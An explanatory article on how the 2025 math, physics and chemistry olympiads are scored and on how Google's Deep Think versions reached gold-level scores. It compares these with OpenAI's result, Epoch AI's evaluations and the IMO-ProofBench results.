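# Gemini 3 Deep Think's gold-medal olympiad results of February 2026

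## How the three olympiads are marked and who gets gold

On 12 February 2026 Google released an upgrade of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini language models that works on several possible solutions at once and takes longer to answer. In its announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, Google claimed gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and on the written sections of that year's International Physics Olympiad (IPhO) and International Chemistry Olympiad (IChO). It reported scores of 81.5% in mathematics, 87.7% in physics and 82.8% in chemistry.

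The olympiads are yearly contests for school students, who travel in small national teams but compete for medals as individuals. The three contests differ in what earns a point and how many points earn a medal, so a percentage score is hard to interpret without knowing the rules of the contest it came from.

### The mathematical olympiad

IMO contestants sit two papers on consecutive mornings, each with three problems to solve in four and a half hours. They may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but no books or calculators. Each solution must be a proof, so a correct answer without an argument earns little. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), each problem is scored in whole points from 0 to 7, for a maximum total of 42.

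IMO marking is partly a negotiation, called coordination. The host country appoints coordinators, mathematicians who each specialise in one problem. A chief coordinator oversees the writing of a marking scheme for every problem, and the jury, which consists of the national team leaders, approves the schemes before the contest. Afterwards, each team's leader and deputy assess their own students' scripts, while the coordinators assess them independently. Two coordinators then meet the leader and deputy to try to agree on a score. If they can't, the dispute goes to the captain for that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the jury. For the host country's students, the leader and deputy of the country that proposed the problem act as coordinators. In July 2025, coordinators also marked the answers of an earlier, specially trained version of Deep Think, and the IMO's president,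 Gregor Dolinar, confirmed that it scored 35 points, according to The Sun's *Humans outperform AI at top maths contest despite gold level scores* (2025).

The jury sets the score needed for each medal after the marking is over. At most half of the contestants may receive a medal, unless two thirds of the jury vote for more, and the numbers of gold, silver and bronze medals must be roughly in the ratio 1:2:3. About one contestant in twelve therefore gets gold. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) reports that since 2015 the jury has voted on charts of medal numbers without seeing the scores behind them. This makes it harder for leaders to vote for boundaries that favour their own team.

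At the 2025 IMO, the medal cutoffs were 35 points for gold, 28 for silver and 19 for bronze. The IMO's *Results* table lists 630 contestants, of whom 72 won gold, 104 silver and 145 bronze. Gold medalists made up 11.4% of the field, while a strict twelfth would have been 52 or 53 students.

The excess arose because many students had the same total. A contestant who solves five problems completely and scores nothing on the sixth gets 35 points, and the score lines in the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) show that three of the six British students did this. Students on equal totals get equal medals, so the jury had to give gold to all of them or none. Myers tried seven formal rules for setting the medal cutoffs on each year's results, and in 2025 all seven produced 72 golds. One of them brings the number of golds as close as possible to a sixth of all medals, here 53.5.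 That rule could only have produced 72 if every higher cutoff gave 35 golds or fewer.

The 2025 IMO's gold cutoff of 35 points was higher than in any year from 2006 to 2024, when it ranged from 24 (in 2021) to 34 (in 2022) depending on how hard the six problems were. "Gold-medal level" at the IMO therefore always refers to a particular year's paper. In 2025 the gold cutoff was seven points above the silver cutoff, the value of one complete problem.

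### The physics olympiad

Physics contestants sit two five-hour examinations, with at least a day's rest between them. The *Statutes of the International Physics Olympiads* allot 30 points to the theory paper and 20 to the experimental paper. At the 2025 contest, held south of Paris, students dropped and rolled steel balls into beds of sand as part of the experimental paper. They had to relate the crater's width to the ball's energy and work out whether the sand slowed the ball by solid friction or by fluid drag (Chandler, 2025, *France hosts 55th International Physics Olympiad*).

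The theory paper had three problems of 10 points each. According to *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (Huang, 2026), the problems averaged about five pages and five figures, whereas an IMO problem usually fits in a paragraph or two. Each physics problem had three or four parts with several sub-problems in each, and later sub-problems often built on earlier results.

Examiners from the host country mark the scripts using a scheme that divides each solution into small steps. An example is *Hydrogen and galaxies* (2025), the first problem of that year's IPhO. It starts from Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom, in which an electron of mass mₑ circles a fixed proton and its angular momentum must be a whole-number multiple n of the constant ħ. Sub-problem A.2, worth half a point, required the radius of the n-th orbit, a formula and a number for the smallest radius r₁, and the electron's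 speed v₁ in the smallest orbit. The paper gave the constant α ≈ 7.27 × 10⁻³, and c is the speed of light.

The solution takes two equations. Newton's second law with the electrical attraction gives mₑv² = αħc/r, and Bohr's condition gives mₑvr = nħ. Eliminating v yields r = n²ħ/(αmₑc). Setting n = 1 gives r₁ = ħ/(αmₑc), about 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, and putting that back into Bohr's condition gives v₁ = αc. Examiners split the half point like this:

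| Step in sub-problem A.2 | Points |
|---|---|
| Formula for the radius of the n-th orbit | 0.1 |
| Formula for r₁ | 0.1 |
| Numerical value of r₁ | 0.1 |
| Formula for v₁ | 0.2 |

A student who derives every formula but miscalculates the result still gets 0.4, while one who stops after finding the general radius gets 0.1. Examiners also allow for rough readings. In sub-problem B.2, students had to estimate the mass of a galaxy's central bulge from a printed curve, and any value within 25% of the official one earned the last 0.1. For some other estimates, the right power of ten was enough. This problem alone has more than seventy separately marked steps, most of them worth 0.1 or 0.2, so a student can lose a few per cent through small, scattered errors without failing any problem.

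Team leaders can dispute the examiners' marks here too, after receiving copies of their students' scripts and having at least twelve hours to mark them. If they cannot agree, the International Board, on which all the leaders sit, decides. After the preliminary marking, the organisers propose the medal cutoffs, with gold for 8% of contestants (rounded up), and the Board votes on them.

### The chemistry olympiad

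In chemistry, the theory paper counts for 60 points and the practical for 40, under the regulations of the IChO (2021). The 2025 theory paper, set in the United Arab Emirates, had nine problems and a five-hour limit. Each problem was worth 6% to 7.5% of a student's final mark, for a total of 60%, according to the IChO's *Theory Exam* (2025).

Examiners mark each problem in raw points, then scale the score to the problem's weight, so the value of a raw point varies widely. A problem on desalinating seawater had 16 raw points for 6.5% of the total, while one on cage-like molecules built around palladium had 111 raw points for 7.5%. A raw point in the desalination problem was worth about six times as much as one in the palladium problem.

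In much of the paper, students draw molecules, write equations and calculate, and full marks for a calculation require the working as well as the answer. Partial credit is less uniform than in physics. In one question, students had to rank three ligands (molecules that bind to a metal atom) by the angle they form with it. The IChO's *Theory Marking Scheme* (2025) gives 4 points for the right order and 2 for the exact reverse. For a set of molecular structures later in the same problem, markers generally took off 2 points for each trivial error. In another question, students lost points for wrong entries in a table, though the score could not fall below zero.

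Under consequential marking, a student who gets an early number wrong still earns marks for later steps that reason soundly from it, so one mistake is not penalised twice. The examiners sometimes also print a fallback value. In a problem about the pressure in tennis balls, for example, students who could not find the rate at which nitrogen leaks out could continue with a supplied figure.

The problem-setters and the student's own mentors, who accompany the team, mark every script independently. They then compare marks, with the problem-setters presenting first, and agree on a score. The International Jury decides the final results. Gold goes to the top 10% to 12% of competitors, with the cut-off set automatically at the widest gap in marks within that range.

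### No gold line for theory alone

Physics and chemistry medals depend on the total score from the theory and laboratory parts, and the laboratory part requires manual work. The IChO's *Practical Exam* (2025) had three problems and lasted five hours. In the first problem, students made a metal complex and handed it in. Examiners dried it, weighed it and measured its purity with a spectrometer. Under the IChO's *Practical Marking Scheme* (2025), a product at least 80% pure earned all 10 purity points. A language model can't do this work, or the physics experiment with balls in sand, from a question paper, so Google's scores cover 30 of the 50 points in physics and 60 of the 100 in chemistry.

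So each contest has an official gold line for the total score, but neither theory paper has its own. Two physics students who both score 24 out of 30 in theory may well receive different medals if one scores 18 in the laboratory, for a total of 42, and the other scores 10, for a total of 34. Comparing a theory score with the 2025 gold lines requires an assumption about the missing laboratory marks. The IMO requires no such assumption because its six written problems are the entire contest.

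### How repeated attempts become one score

A student sits an olympiad once, but a developer can give a model the same exam as often as it likes, and the answers will vary because language models generate text partly at random. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the technical note that accompanied the release, gives the mathematics score as an average over four complete attempts at the exam, or *runs*, and the physics and chemistry scores as averages over eight.

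Averaging several runs makes the score depend less on luck, but the average may not match the score of any single run. If four runs at the 2025 IMO scored 35, 35, 35 and 28 points, three would earn gold and one silver, but their average would be 33.25 points (79.2%), which is below the gold line.

The olympiad scores are also *pass@1* scores, meaning that each attempt is scored as it stands, without picking the best of several. For a separate benchmark in condensed-matter physics, Google DeepMind used pass@8, which counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds. A problem that a model solves in two of eight attempts therefore counts as 25% under pass@1 and as fully solved under pass@8. Deep Think's parallel lines of solution do not count as separate attempts, because the system settles on one answer before anyone marks it.

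Running a nine-problem chemistry paper eight times produces 72 long answers to mark. Developers often mark such answers with a *model judge*, a language model that compares another model's answer with a reference solution and awards marks. Google used Gemini to judge the physics and chemistry answers, and independent human experts to judge the IMO proofs.

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which can raise its score without improving its ability. The olympiads guard against contestants seeing questions in advance. IMO problems must be new, and leaders who have seen them may not communicate with their students until the second paper is over. But when Google released the upgrade, the 2025 papers had been public for about seven months. A developer's stated "knowledge cutoff" does not establish whether a model was trained on them. Huang points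 out that the date usually describes the text used in pre-training, the first and largest stage, and that developers can add newer material in post-training, when they train the model on high-quality reasoning problems.

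## July 2025: five of six problems, marked by the olympiad's own graders

Google had already tried the 2025 mathematics papers seven months before the February release. That attempt came only days after the contest, too soon for the problems to be in a model's training data. On 21 July 2025, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a specially trained version of Deep Think had solved five of the six problems. It scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the minimum for gold.

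### What Google entered

The July 2025 version worked directly from the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, within the four and a half hours that students have for each paper. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that it had no internet access and no tools, such as a program for calculating or checking proofs.

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems and earned 28 points, a silver-medal score. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, which let a computer check every step of a proof. The systems then needed two to three days of computation.

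Deep Think was a mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google had introduced in May 2025. For the olympiad, the team trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Luong and Lockhart call their techniques novel and say they used data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. They also thank fifty experts by name for supplying data and evaluations.

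The team also gave the model a curated corpus of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and added general hints on approaching IMO problems to its instructions. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*, the corpus held solutions to past IMO problems, and the olympiad version also had more thinking time. Luong and Lockhart write only that the model had "access" to the corpus, which could mean that it trained on the solutions or that it could look them up while working.

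Ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.5% on the same problems, or about 13 points. The Decoder reports that DeepMind researcher Vinay Ramasesh said a Deep Think system could reach the same gold-medal score without the IMO material or the special instructions. If he is right, neither was needed for the medal. The extra reinforcement learning, the thinking time, or Deep Think's way of working on several solutions at once may have made the difference.

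There is some evidence that a lot could be done without retraining. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) mentions a UCLA professor who reported a gold-medal score from ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro using only a scaffold, a program that prompts the model repeatedly and feeds its own answers back to it. However, commenters on the LessWrong post *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* pointed out that some of the prompts told the model which method to try, suggesting induction for problem 1 and analytic geometry for problem 2. Google describes its own hints as general, though Luong and Lockhart do not quote them.

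### How Deep Think looks for a proof

An ordinary reasoning model writes out one chain of thought before it answers. If that chain starts with a wrong approach, the model has to detect the mistake and backtrack, and the time spent on it is lost. Deep Think develops several possible solutions at the same time, combines their results and then gives a single final answer. Google calls this *parallel thinking*.

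Combining attempts could help a lot with a proof, because one might reach the right answer without proving it while another contains the missing lemma. But Luong and Lockhart don't explain how the system combines attempts. They don't say how many run in parallel, whether attempts can use one another's results midway or only at the end, how the system chooses between two that disagree, or how much computing power the six problems took.

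A simpler and better documented method is to generate several answers and select the best. According to Epoch AI, MathArena, which tests publicly available models on new contests, had each model write 32 answers and then judge them against one another in a knock-out tournament. The mathematician Emily Riehl, in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, objects that methods of this kind make the contest with students uneven, as if several students worked separately, then met to choose the best solution and handed in only that one. Human scores would probably rise too if the rules allowed this.

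Deep Think's method is open to much the same objection. The limit of four and a half hours restricts how long a single line of reasoning can run, but not how many a data centre can run at once. The amount of computing also affects the result. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in February that Deep Think's score on IMO-ProofBench Advanced, a test of olympiad-style proofs, rose as high as 90% as the model spent more computing on its answers. The faster variant that Google released to subscribers in August 2025 reached only a bronze-level score on the 2025 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*.

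Google has been more open about Aletheia, a research agent that runs on top of Deep Think. In Aletheia, a generator proposes a solution, and a verifier accepts it, passes it to a reviser for small repairs, or sends the generator back to the start. Because this loop runs outside Deep Think, it doesn't show how the July 2025 version merged its parallel attempts.

### Five complete proofs

The model earned full marks on problems 1 to 5 and nothing on problem 6. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems on a scale of his own, and Epoch AI set out his ratings for 2025:

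| Problem | Field | Chen's difficulty rating | Deep Think's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | 7 |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | 7 |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | 7 |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | 7 |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | 0 |

An IMO usually has two easy problems, two medium ones and two hard ones. The 2025 IMO had only one hard problem, and it was very hard. Chen's ratings go back to 2000, and only one other year had at least five problems rated 25 or lower.

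Epoch AI concludes that we can learn little about progress in AI mathematics from the gold medal. In May 2025, Deep Think had already solved a US national olympiad problem rated 30 for difficulty. AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. None of the problems Deep Think solved for gold in 2025 was as hard as the hardest one AlphaProof solved for silver in 2024, so it is hard to rank the two systems by their medals.

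Problem 3, the hardest of the five, concerns functions f from the positive integers to the positive integers. Such a function is "bonza" if f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for all positive integers a and b. The task is to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) is at most cn for every bonza function f and every positive integer n.

The proof starts by setting b equal to a, which shows that f(a) must divide aᵃ. Trying prime numbers then shows that either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. In the second case, suppose that some odd prime r divides f(n). Since f(r) = 1, setting a = n and b = r in the original condition shows that f(n) divides rⁿ − 1. So r would also have to divide rⁿ − 1, which is impossible because rⁿ − 1 is one less than a multiple of r. Hence f(n) is always a power of 2. Bounding this power gives f(n) ≤ 4n, and an example that reaches 4n for some n completes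 the proof that c = 4.

Each step is the obvious one to take after the last, and Epoch AI found that the proofs by Google's and OpenAI's models followed the same steps with small variations. Chen was a coordinator for this problem in 2025 and describes the work in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, a post on his blog, where he writes as vEnhance (2025). He tried the problem early one morning, solved it fully within about an hour, and knew from this that the medal cutoffs would be high.

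The proof of problem 1, which earned seven points, was less like a human one. The problem asks how a set of n lines can cover a triangular array of points, and how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. Someone looking at a drawing can see that for n ≥ 4 one of the lines has to run along a side. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle with the same property, and repeating this reduces the problem to n = 3, which is easy to check. Google's model reached the same reduction through paragraphs of algebra, which Epoch AI puts down to a lack of spatial intuition. One LessWrong commenter found Google's approach less intuitive than the usual one but much neater. Another disagreed about the neatness but liked the lemma.

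Epoch AI does find the model's reliability impressive. The model could submit only one answer to each problem, and no computer checked its reasoning along the way, yet none of its five proofs had a logical gap. Language models had often produced arguments that read well but failed at some step.

### Problem 6

The last problem is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that will cover a 2025 by 2025 grid of unit squares except for exactly one square in each row and each column. The tiles can differ in size, but they must follow the grid lines and may not overlap. *IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2025) gives the full text.

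The right answer is 2,112 tiles. A natural first idea is to leave the squares along a diagonal uncovered, which splits the rest of the grid into two staircase shapes that need 2,024 tiles each, or 4,048 in total.

A grid of 4 by 4 shows where the saving comes from. The diagonal arrangement needs six tiles there. The one below needs five, with each letter standing for a tile and each dot for an uncovered square:

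```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

The uncovered squares sit around the corners of the big central tile, so one large square replaces several thin strips. This saves more tiles as the grid grows. Since 2025 is 45 × 45, the same pattern fills most of the full grid with 44 × 44 = 1,936 square tiles, each 45 by 45. Another 44 narrower tiles fit along each of the four edges, adding 176 for a total of 2,112. A contestant who finds this arrangement must still prove that no other uses fewer tiles, which takes a long argument.

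Google's model did not get that far. Junehyuk Jung, a lead on the olympiad team, explained that it had started from a false hypothesis (Whitwam, 2025, *Gemini Deep Think learns math, wins gold medal at International Math Olympiad*). Parallel attempts don't help much if they all share the same wrong assumption. No other language model seems to have found the number either. Epoch AI infers this because MathArena's marking scheme gives one point for an arrangement with 2,112 tiles, and no AI system earned partial credit.

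Few students did better on problem 6. According to Willison, six of the 630 contestants got all seven points and 55 more got partial credit, which leaves 569 with zero. Some reports, including Whitwam's, give five solvers, probably because they confused solvers of problem 6 with students who had perfect totals. Free Malaysia Today's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) reports that five students scored a perfect 42. The official ranking of the International Mathematical Olympiad is consistent with this, since the student in sixth place has 40 points. The sixth solver must therefore have lost points on another problem.

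With 35 points, Deep Think would have shared 27th place in that ranking, as did a Chinese contestant with the same marks, five sevens and a zero. Twenty-six students scored higher, and the other 46 gold medallists all had 35 points.

### What the IMO confirmed

Luong and Lockhart write that IMO coordinators graded and certified the answers using the same criteria they use for students. They quote IMO president Dolinar as saying that graders found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow".

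According to a note at the foot of their announcement, the IMO confirmed that the submitted answers were complete and correct, but did not review the system, the processes or the underlying model. Dolinar said in a statement quoted by Scientific American that the IMO could not check how much computing a company had used, whether people had been involved, or whether the results could be reproduced.

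A coordinator can check a proof without knowing who or what wrote it, so the correctness of the five solutions is as well established as that of any student's. Invigilators can also see that students work alone and stop on time, but for Deep Think, the only evidence of the time limit and the absence of human help is Google's account. The coordinators marked only one set of answers, so their marks don't show how the model would have done on a second try.

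Two people who worked on the marking in 2025 objected to the word "official" in the companies' announcements. One of them, sragavan99 (2025), in *IMO 2025*, called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because asking a few individual coordinators is very different from using channels endorsed by the heads of problem-setting and coordination. According to sragavan99, employees of one AI company approached graders with laptops at the dinner after the closing ceremony and asked them to mark solutions on the spot.

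*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes the same scene and notes that such a reading leaves out the confidential marking scheme, the team leaders' arguments, and the discussions among coordinators that keep marks consistent across scripts. It adds that there were no formal rules for AI entries. A company could have kept a poor result quiet, whereas a student's mark is published even if it is zero.

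Neither writer names Google, and Dolinar's confirmation gave Google's score the organisation's backing. It is less clear how closely the marking resembled ordinary coordination, but this matters less for five complete proofs and one failure than for half-finished solutions, where partial credit is open to argument. Google also published its solutions, so any mathematician could check them for gaps. A LessWrong commenter who read the answers to problems 1, 4 and 5 by both companies' models expected full marks for all of them.

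### OpenAI's matching score

OpenAI had announced the same result two days before Google. It used an experimental language model that it did not plan to release for several months. The model solved problems 1 to 5, produced no solution to problem 6 and scored 35 points, according to the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. It too worked in ordinary language, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. An OpenAI researcher said the model knew it had no answer to problem 6.

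OpenAI's proofs were harder to read than Google's. They were terse, more like private notes than a finished solution, with sentences such as "So cannot." One reader quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* thought a Google proof was good and found OpenAI's proof of the same problem impenetrable.

*Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* (Jackson, 2025) reports that OpenAI had three former IMO medallists mark each proof independently, and that they agreed unanimously on the scores. Luong objected that the medallists had not used the IMO's official guidelines, so OpenAI could not verify its claim to gold. The objection has some substance, because both companies' models scored exactly the minimum for gold, and losing one point on any of the five proofs would have meant silver. The official schemes can also be strict. Chen recalls having to call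 over the captain for problem 3 several times to assure team leaders that the marking was that harsh. Still, the medallists marked complete proofs, which OpenAI also published, and no one seems to have found a gap that would cost a point. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) still noted the difference in marking between the two results in November 2026.

OpenAI did not go through the IMO. Noam Brown, one of its researchers, said the organisers had written about two months earlier to offer a version of the contest in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language. Brown said nobody had approached it about an ordinary-language option, which is what Google ended up with.

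The companies also quarrelled over when to publish. According to sragavan99, OpenAI announced its score at about 6 p.m. Australian eastern time on Saturday 19 July, within an hour of the students receiving their medals. Brown said that an IMO board member had asked OpenAI to wait until after the award ceremony, that it had done so, and that nobody had asked for a longer delay. But Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whom Willison quotes, said the board had originally asked all AI companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received the acclaim they deserved.

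The two accounts are compatible if the IMO told the companies different things, which is plausible because only one of them was taking part officially. Jackson found no agreement on how long official participants had to wait. Some people said a week and others said ten days. Google published on the Monday, before either period had passed, and Hassabis said that it had permission. In sragavan99's view, the harm had already been done by then, because most of the press coverage was about the machines rather than the students, who had worked for years for their medals.

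## August 2025 to January 2026: the versions of Deep Think between the two results

Between July 2025 and February 2026, Google used the name Deep Think for at least five different systems, and even its own staff could mix them up. On 1 August 2025, Google's Logan Kilpatrick announced that the model "that won the IMO Gold Medal" was now in the Gemini app. He then posted a correction, which Willison (2025) reproduces: subscribers were getting a faster variation of it. These are the versions that matter for the olympiad results:

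| Date | Version | Base model | Who could use it | Olympiad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | July 2025 version | Gemini 2.5 | Google; from August, also a few mathematicians | 35 of 42 points (83.3%) on IMO 2025 |
| 1 August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Subscribers to Google AI Ultra | 60.7% on IMO 2025 |
| 4 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Gemini 3 Pro | Ultra subscribers | None given at release |
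| January 2026 | "Advanced version, Jan 2026" | A Gemini model without a public name | Google's researchers | Problem 6 of IMO 2025, in two stages |
| 12 February 2026 | Upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think | Gemini 3, as of February 2026 | Ultra subscribers and selected API users | 81.5% on IMO 2025 |

*Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) mentions an updated version, not included in the table, that did similarly well at a programming contest for university students later in 2025.

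### The August release

The July 2025 version took hours on a hard problem. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* presented the August 2025 version as faster and better suited to daily use. Subscribers got a fixed number of prompts a day. Their plan cost $250 a month, according to Willison (2025) in *Deep Think in the Gemini app*.

The faster version scored lower. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports 60.7% on IMO 2025 from the company's own tests, or 25.5 points out of 42, which is above the bronze cutoff of 19 but below the 28 needed for silver. This figure comes from single attempts, whereas the card's scores for other models come from MathArena's best-of-32 tournaments. Even with that advantage, Grok 4 scored 21% and OpenAI's o3 scored 17%.

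The card lists the same special training for the August version as Luong and Lockhart listed for the July one, including the corpus of worked solutions. The 9.5-point drop is therefore probably due more to shorter thinking time than to different training.

### Epoch AI's test on harder problems

Google commissioned Epoch AI to study the August 2025 version, and Epoch AI kept editorial control. The model set a record on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of advanced problems with short answers, solving 29% of the problems in the three lower tiers and 10% of those in the hardest tier. Epoch AI also gave the model two problems from the 2024 IMO, ten times each, and it failed all twenty attempts.

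Chen rates these problems 35 and 40 for difficulty, between the two hardest problems of 2025, which are rated 25 and 50. These problems were public before the model's knowledge cutoff of January 2025, so a correct solution could have come from memory, but that can't explain a failure.

In the first problem, a snail called Turbo has to cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last has one hidden monster, and no column has more than one. When Turbo meets a monster, he goes back to the top but remembers where it was. The task is to find the fewest attempts that guarantee he gets across. The answer is 3, whereas trying the columns one by one could take 2,023.

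On his first attempt, Turbo walks along the second row until he finds its monster. If the monster isn't at the edge of the board, he can pass it on the left or the right, step in underneath it and go straight down, because its column has no other monster. Each route has only one risky cell. Both risky cells are in the third row, which has just one monster, so at least one route is safe.

If the first monster is at the edge, Turbo uses his second attempt to go down the board in a diagonal staircase. He either gets across or finds another monster. If he finds one, he can use his third attempt to walk along its row to the edge column and go down from there, because neither that row nor that column has a second monster.

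The August 2025 version gave the right number in four of ten attempts, but its reasoning was completely wrong. It sent Turbo down two neighbouring columns and argued that a third attempt by Turbo had to succeed, without describing that attempt. In four of the other six attempts, the model answered 2,022.

The second problem concerns functions f on the rational numbers. For every x and y, at least one of two equations must hold: f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y). Contestants had to find the largest possible number of different values of f(r) + f(−r), which is 2. Only 1% of them got full marks, though AlphaProof solved it in 2024. In nine of its ten attempts, the August 2025 version gave the answer as 1. In the other, which switched briefly into Thai, it found a function that gives two values but used a made-up result to argue that no function gives more.

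Made-up results were a wider weakness. The mathematician Paata Ivanisvili tried the model on eight problems from his own research. On six of them, it cited work that didn't exist or didn't contain the cited result.

Two problems are a small sample, but IMO 2025 had none of similar difficulty. Five of its problems were easy to medium, and one was extremely hard. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro earned substantial partial credit on three of the five, so Epoch AI didn't find the August version's 61% score informative either way.

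### Five of six problems from an ordinary model

The UCLA scaffold reached a gold-medal score with ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is another reason to doubt IMO 2025 as a measure. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes how the scaffold works and reports that it solved problems 1 to 5.

Gemini 2.5 Pro could spend at most 32,768 tokens (words or fragments of words) on thinking about one query. Huang and Yang found that it used up almost all of this on its first try at an IMO problem, and that it typically needed more. Their pipeline spreads the work over many queries:

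1. The model writes a solution.
2. It reviews and improves the solution with a fresh thinking budget.
3. Under a new prompt that casts it as a strict grader, it lists every critical error and every gap in the justification.
4. It can check this list and delete complaints that are mistaken.
5. It revises the proof and returns to step 3.

The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes the grader five times. If a proof never reaches five passes, the whole procedure can start over.

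Huang and Yang solved the same five problems with Grok 4 and GPT-5 in place of Gemini. MathArena also tested their method with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, which took place after they had published their code. The method scored 94.5%, against 57.7% for the model alone.

### IMO-ProofBench

A longer test separates these systems much better. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) describes IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems that Google used to prepare for the 2025 IMO. Every problem requires a full proof, which human experts mark from 0 to 7. The suggested marks are 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly wrong attempt with some relevant results, and 0 for anything else, but markers can give any whole number in that range.

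Half of the problems form a basic set, and the other half form an advanced set of five complete papers in the style of the IMO. IMO medallists wrote three of these papers specially. Another is the 2025 US national olympiad (USAMO), unchanged. The last is the 2024 IMO, altered to make it harder for a model to reproduce a solution it has seen. Turbo, for example, became a stone on a board of 3,002 by 3,001 cells.

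The advanced set gave these scores:

| System | All 30 problems | 18 new problems | 6 altered IMO 2024 problems | 6 USAMO 2025 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 version | 65.7% | 61.1% | 76.2% | 69.0% |
| August 2025 version | 37.6% | 31.7% | 40.5% | 52.4% |
| Huang and Yang's pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.8% | 17.5% | 19.1% | 52.4% |
| Grok 4 (heavy) | 23.3% | 11.1% | 7.1% | 76.2% |
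| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 17.6% | 15.9% | 7.1% | 33.3% |

The July version and the pipeline had each solved five problems at IMO 2025, but here the July version scored more than two and a half times as high as the pipeline. The August version had reached only bronze level at the IMO, but it also clearly outscored the pipeline here. These results are good evidence for Epoch AI's view that the 2025 IMO paper was a poor measure of ability.

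Google had built the benchmark and used it while developing the July version, and it ran Huang and Yang's pipeline itself. These advantages could account for some of the 41-point gap between the two systems, but are unlikely to account for most of it.

Comparing scores by problem source helps distinguish general ability from familiarity with published problems. Grok 4 (heavy) scored 76.2% on the USAMO problems and 11.1% on the new ones, and the pipeline had a similar but smaller gap. Luong and colleagues suspect that some models overfit, meaning that they learned the published problems too closely and do badly on unfamiliar ones. The July version scored only eight percentage points lower on the new problems than on the USAMO. It also earned nearly twice as many marks on the new problems as the August version, so its lead can't come only from remembering published solutions.

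The USAMO paper may have been easier than the new ones, which would also produce a gap. With six problems in a group, one complete proof is worth almost 17 percentage points. The comparison is most informative for Grok 4 (heavy), whose gap is far too large for one lucky proof to explain.

### December 2025: Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google announced Gemini 3 Deep Think in November 2025 but held it back for extra safety testing, according to Android Central's *Gemini 3 Deep Think is Google's 'most advanced reasoning feature'*. The new version replaced the August one in the Gemini app on 4 December. 9to5Google's *Google rolling out Gemini 3 Deep Think to AI Ultra* (2025) noted that answers usually took a few minutes.

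The release announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025), mentions the gold medals of earlier versions but gives no olympiad score for the new one. It reports 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. In February 2026 Google reported 84.6% on the same test for an upgrade of the same name, so a score for "Gemini 3 Deep Think" is ambiguous without a date.

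### January 2026: more computation, higher scores

Deep Think works on several ideas at once, so researchers can easily vary how much computation it spends on a problem. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested the January 2026 version at different levels of computation on the advanced set of IMO-ProofBench. They ran it once per problem at each level, without tools, and human experts marked the proofs. The score rose with computation and peaked at about 90%. The January version needed about a hundredth of the July version's computation to reach the same score.

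It also solved the altered version of the snail problem. The model's knowledge cutoff was later than the 2024 IMO, so it may have seen solutions to the original. But it succeeded only after Feng and colleagues raised the computation to 2⁸ on their scale, which would be odd if it were reciting a solution. Its proof also differed from the well-known ones, because it kept track of which columns were "safe" and which were "trapped" instead of drawing staircases.

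The researchers then tried problem 6 of IMO 2025, the tiling problem on which the July version had scored no points. They gave the model only the problem statement and used a much higher level of computation, 2¹². It found the right arrangement of 2,112 tiles and gave a sound outline of why no arrangement uses fewer.

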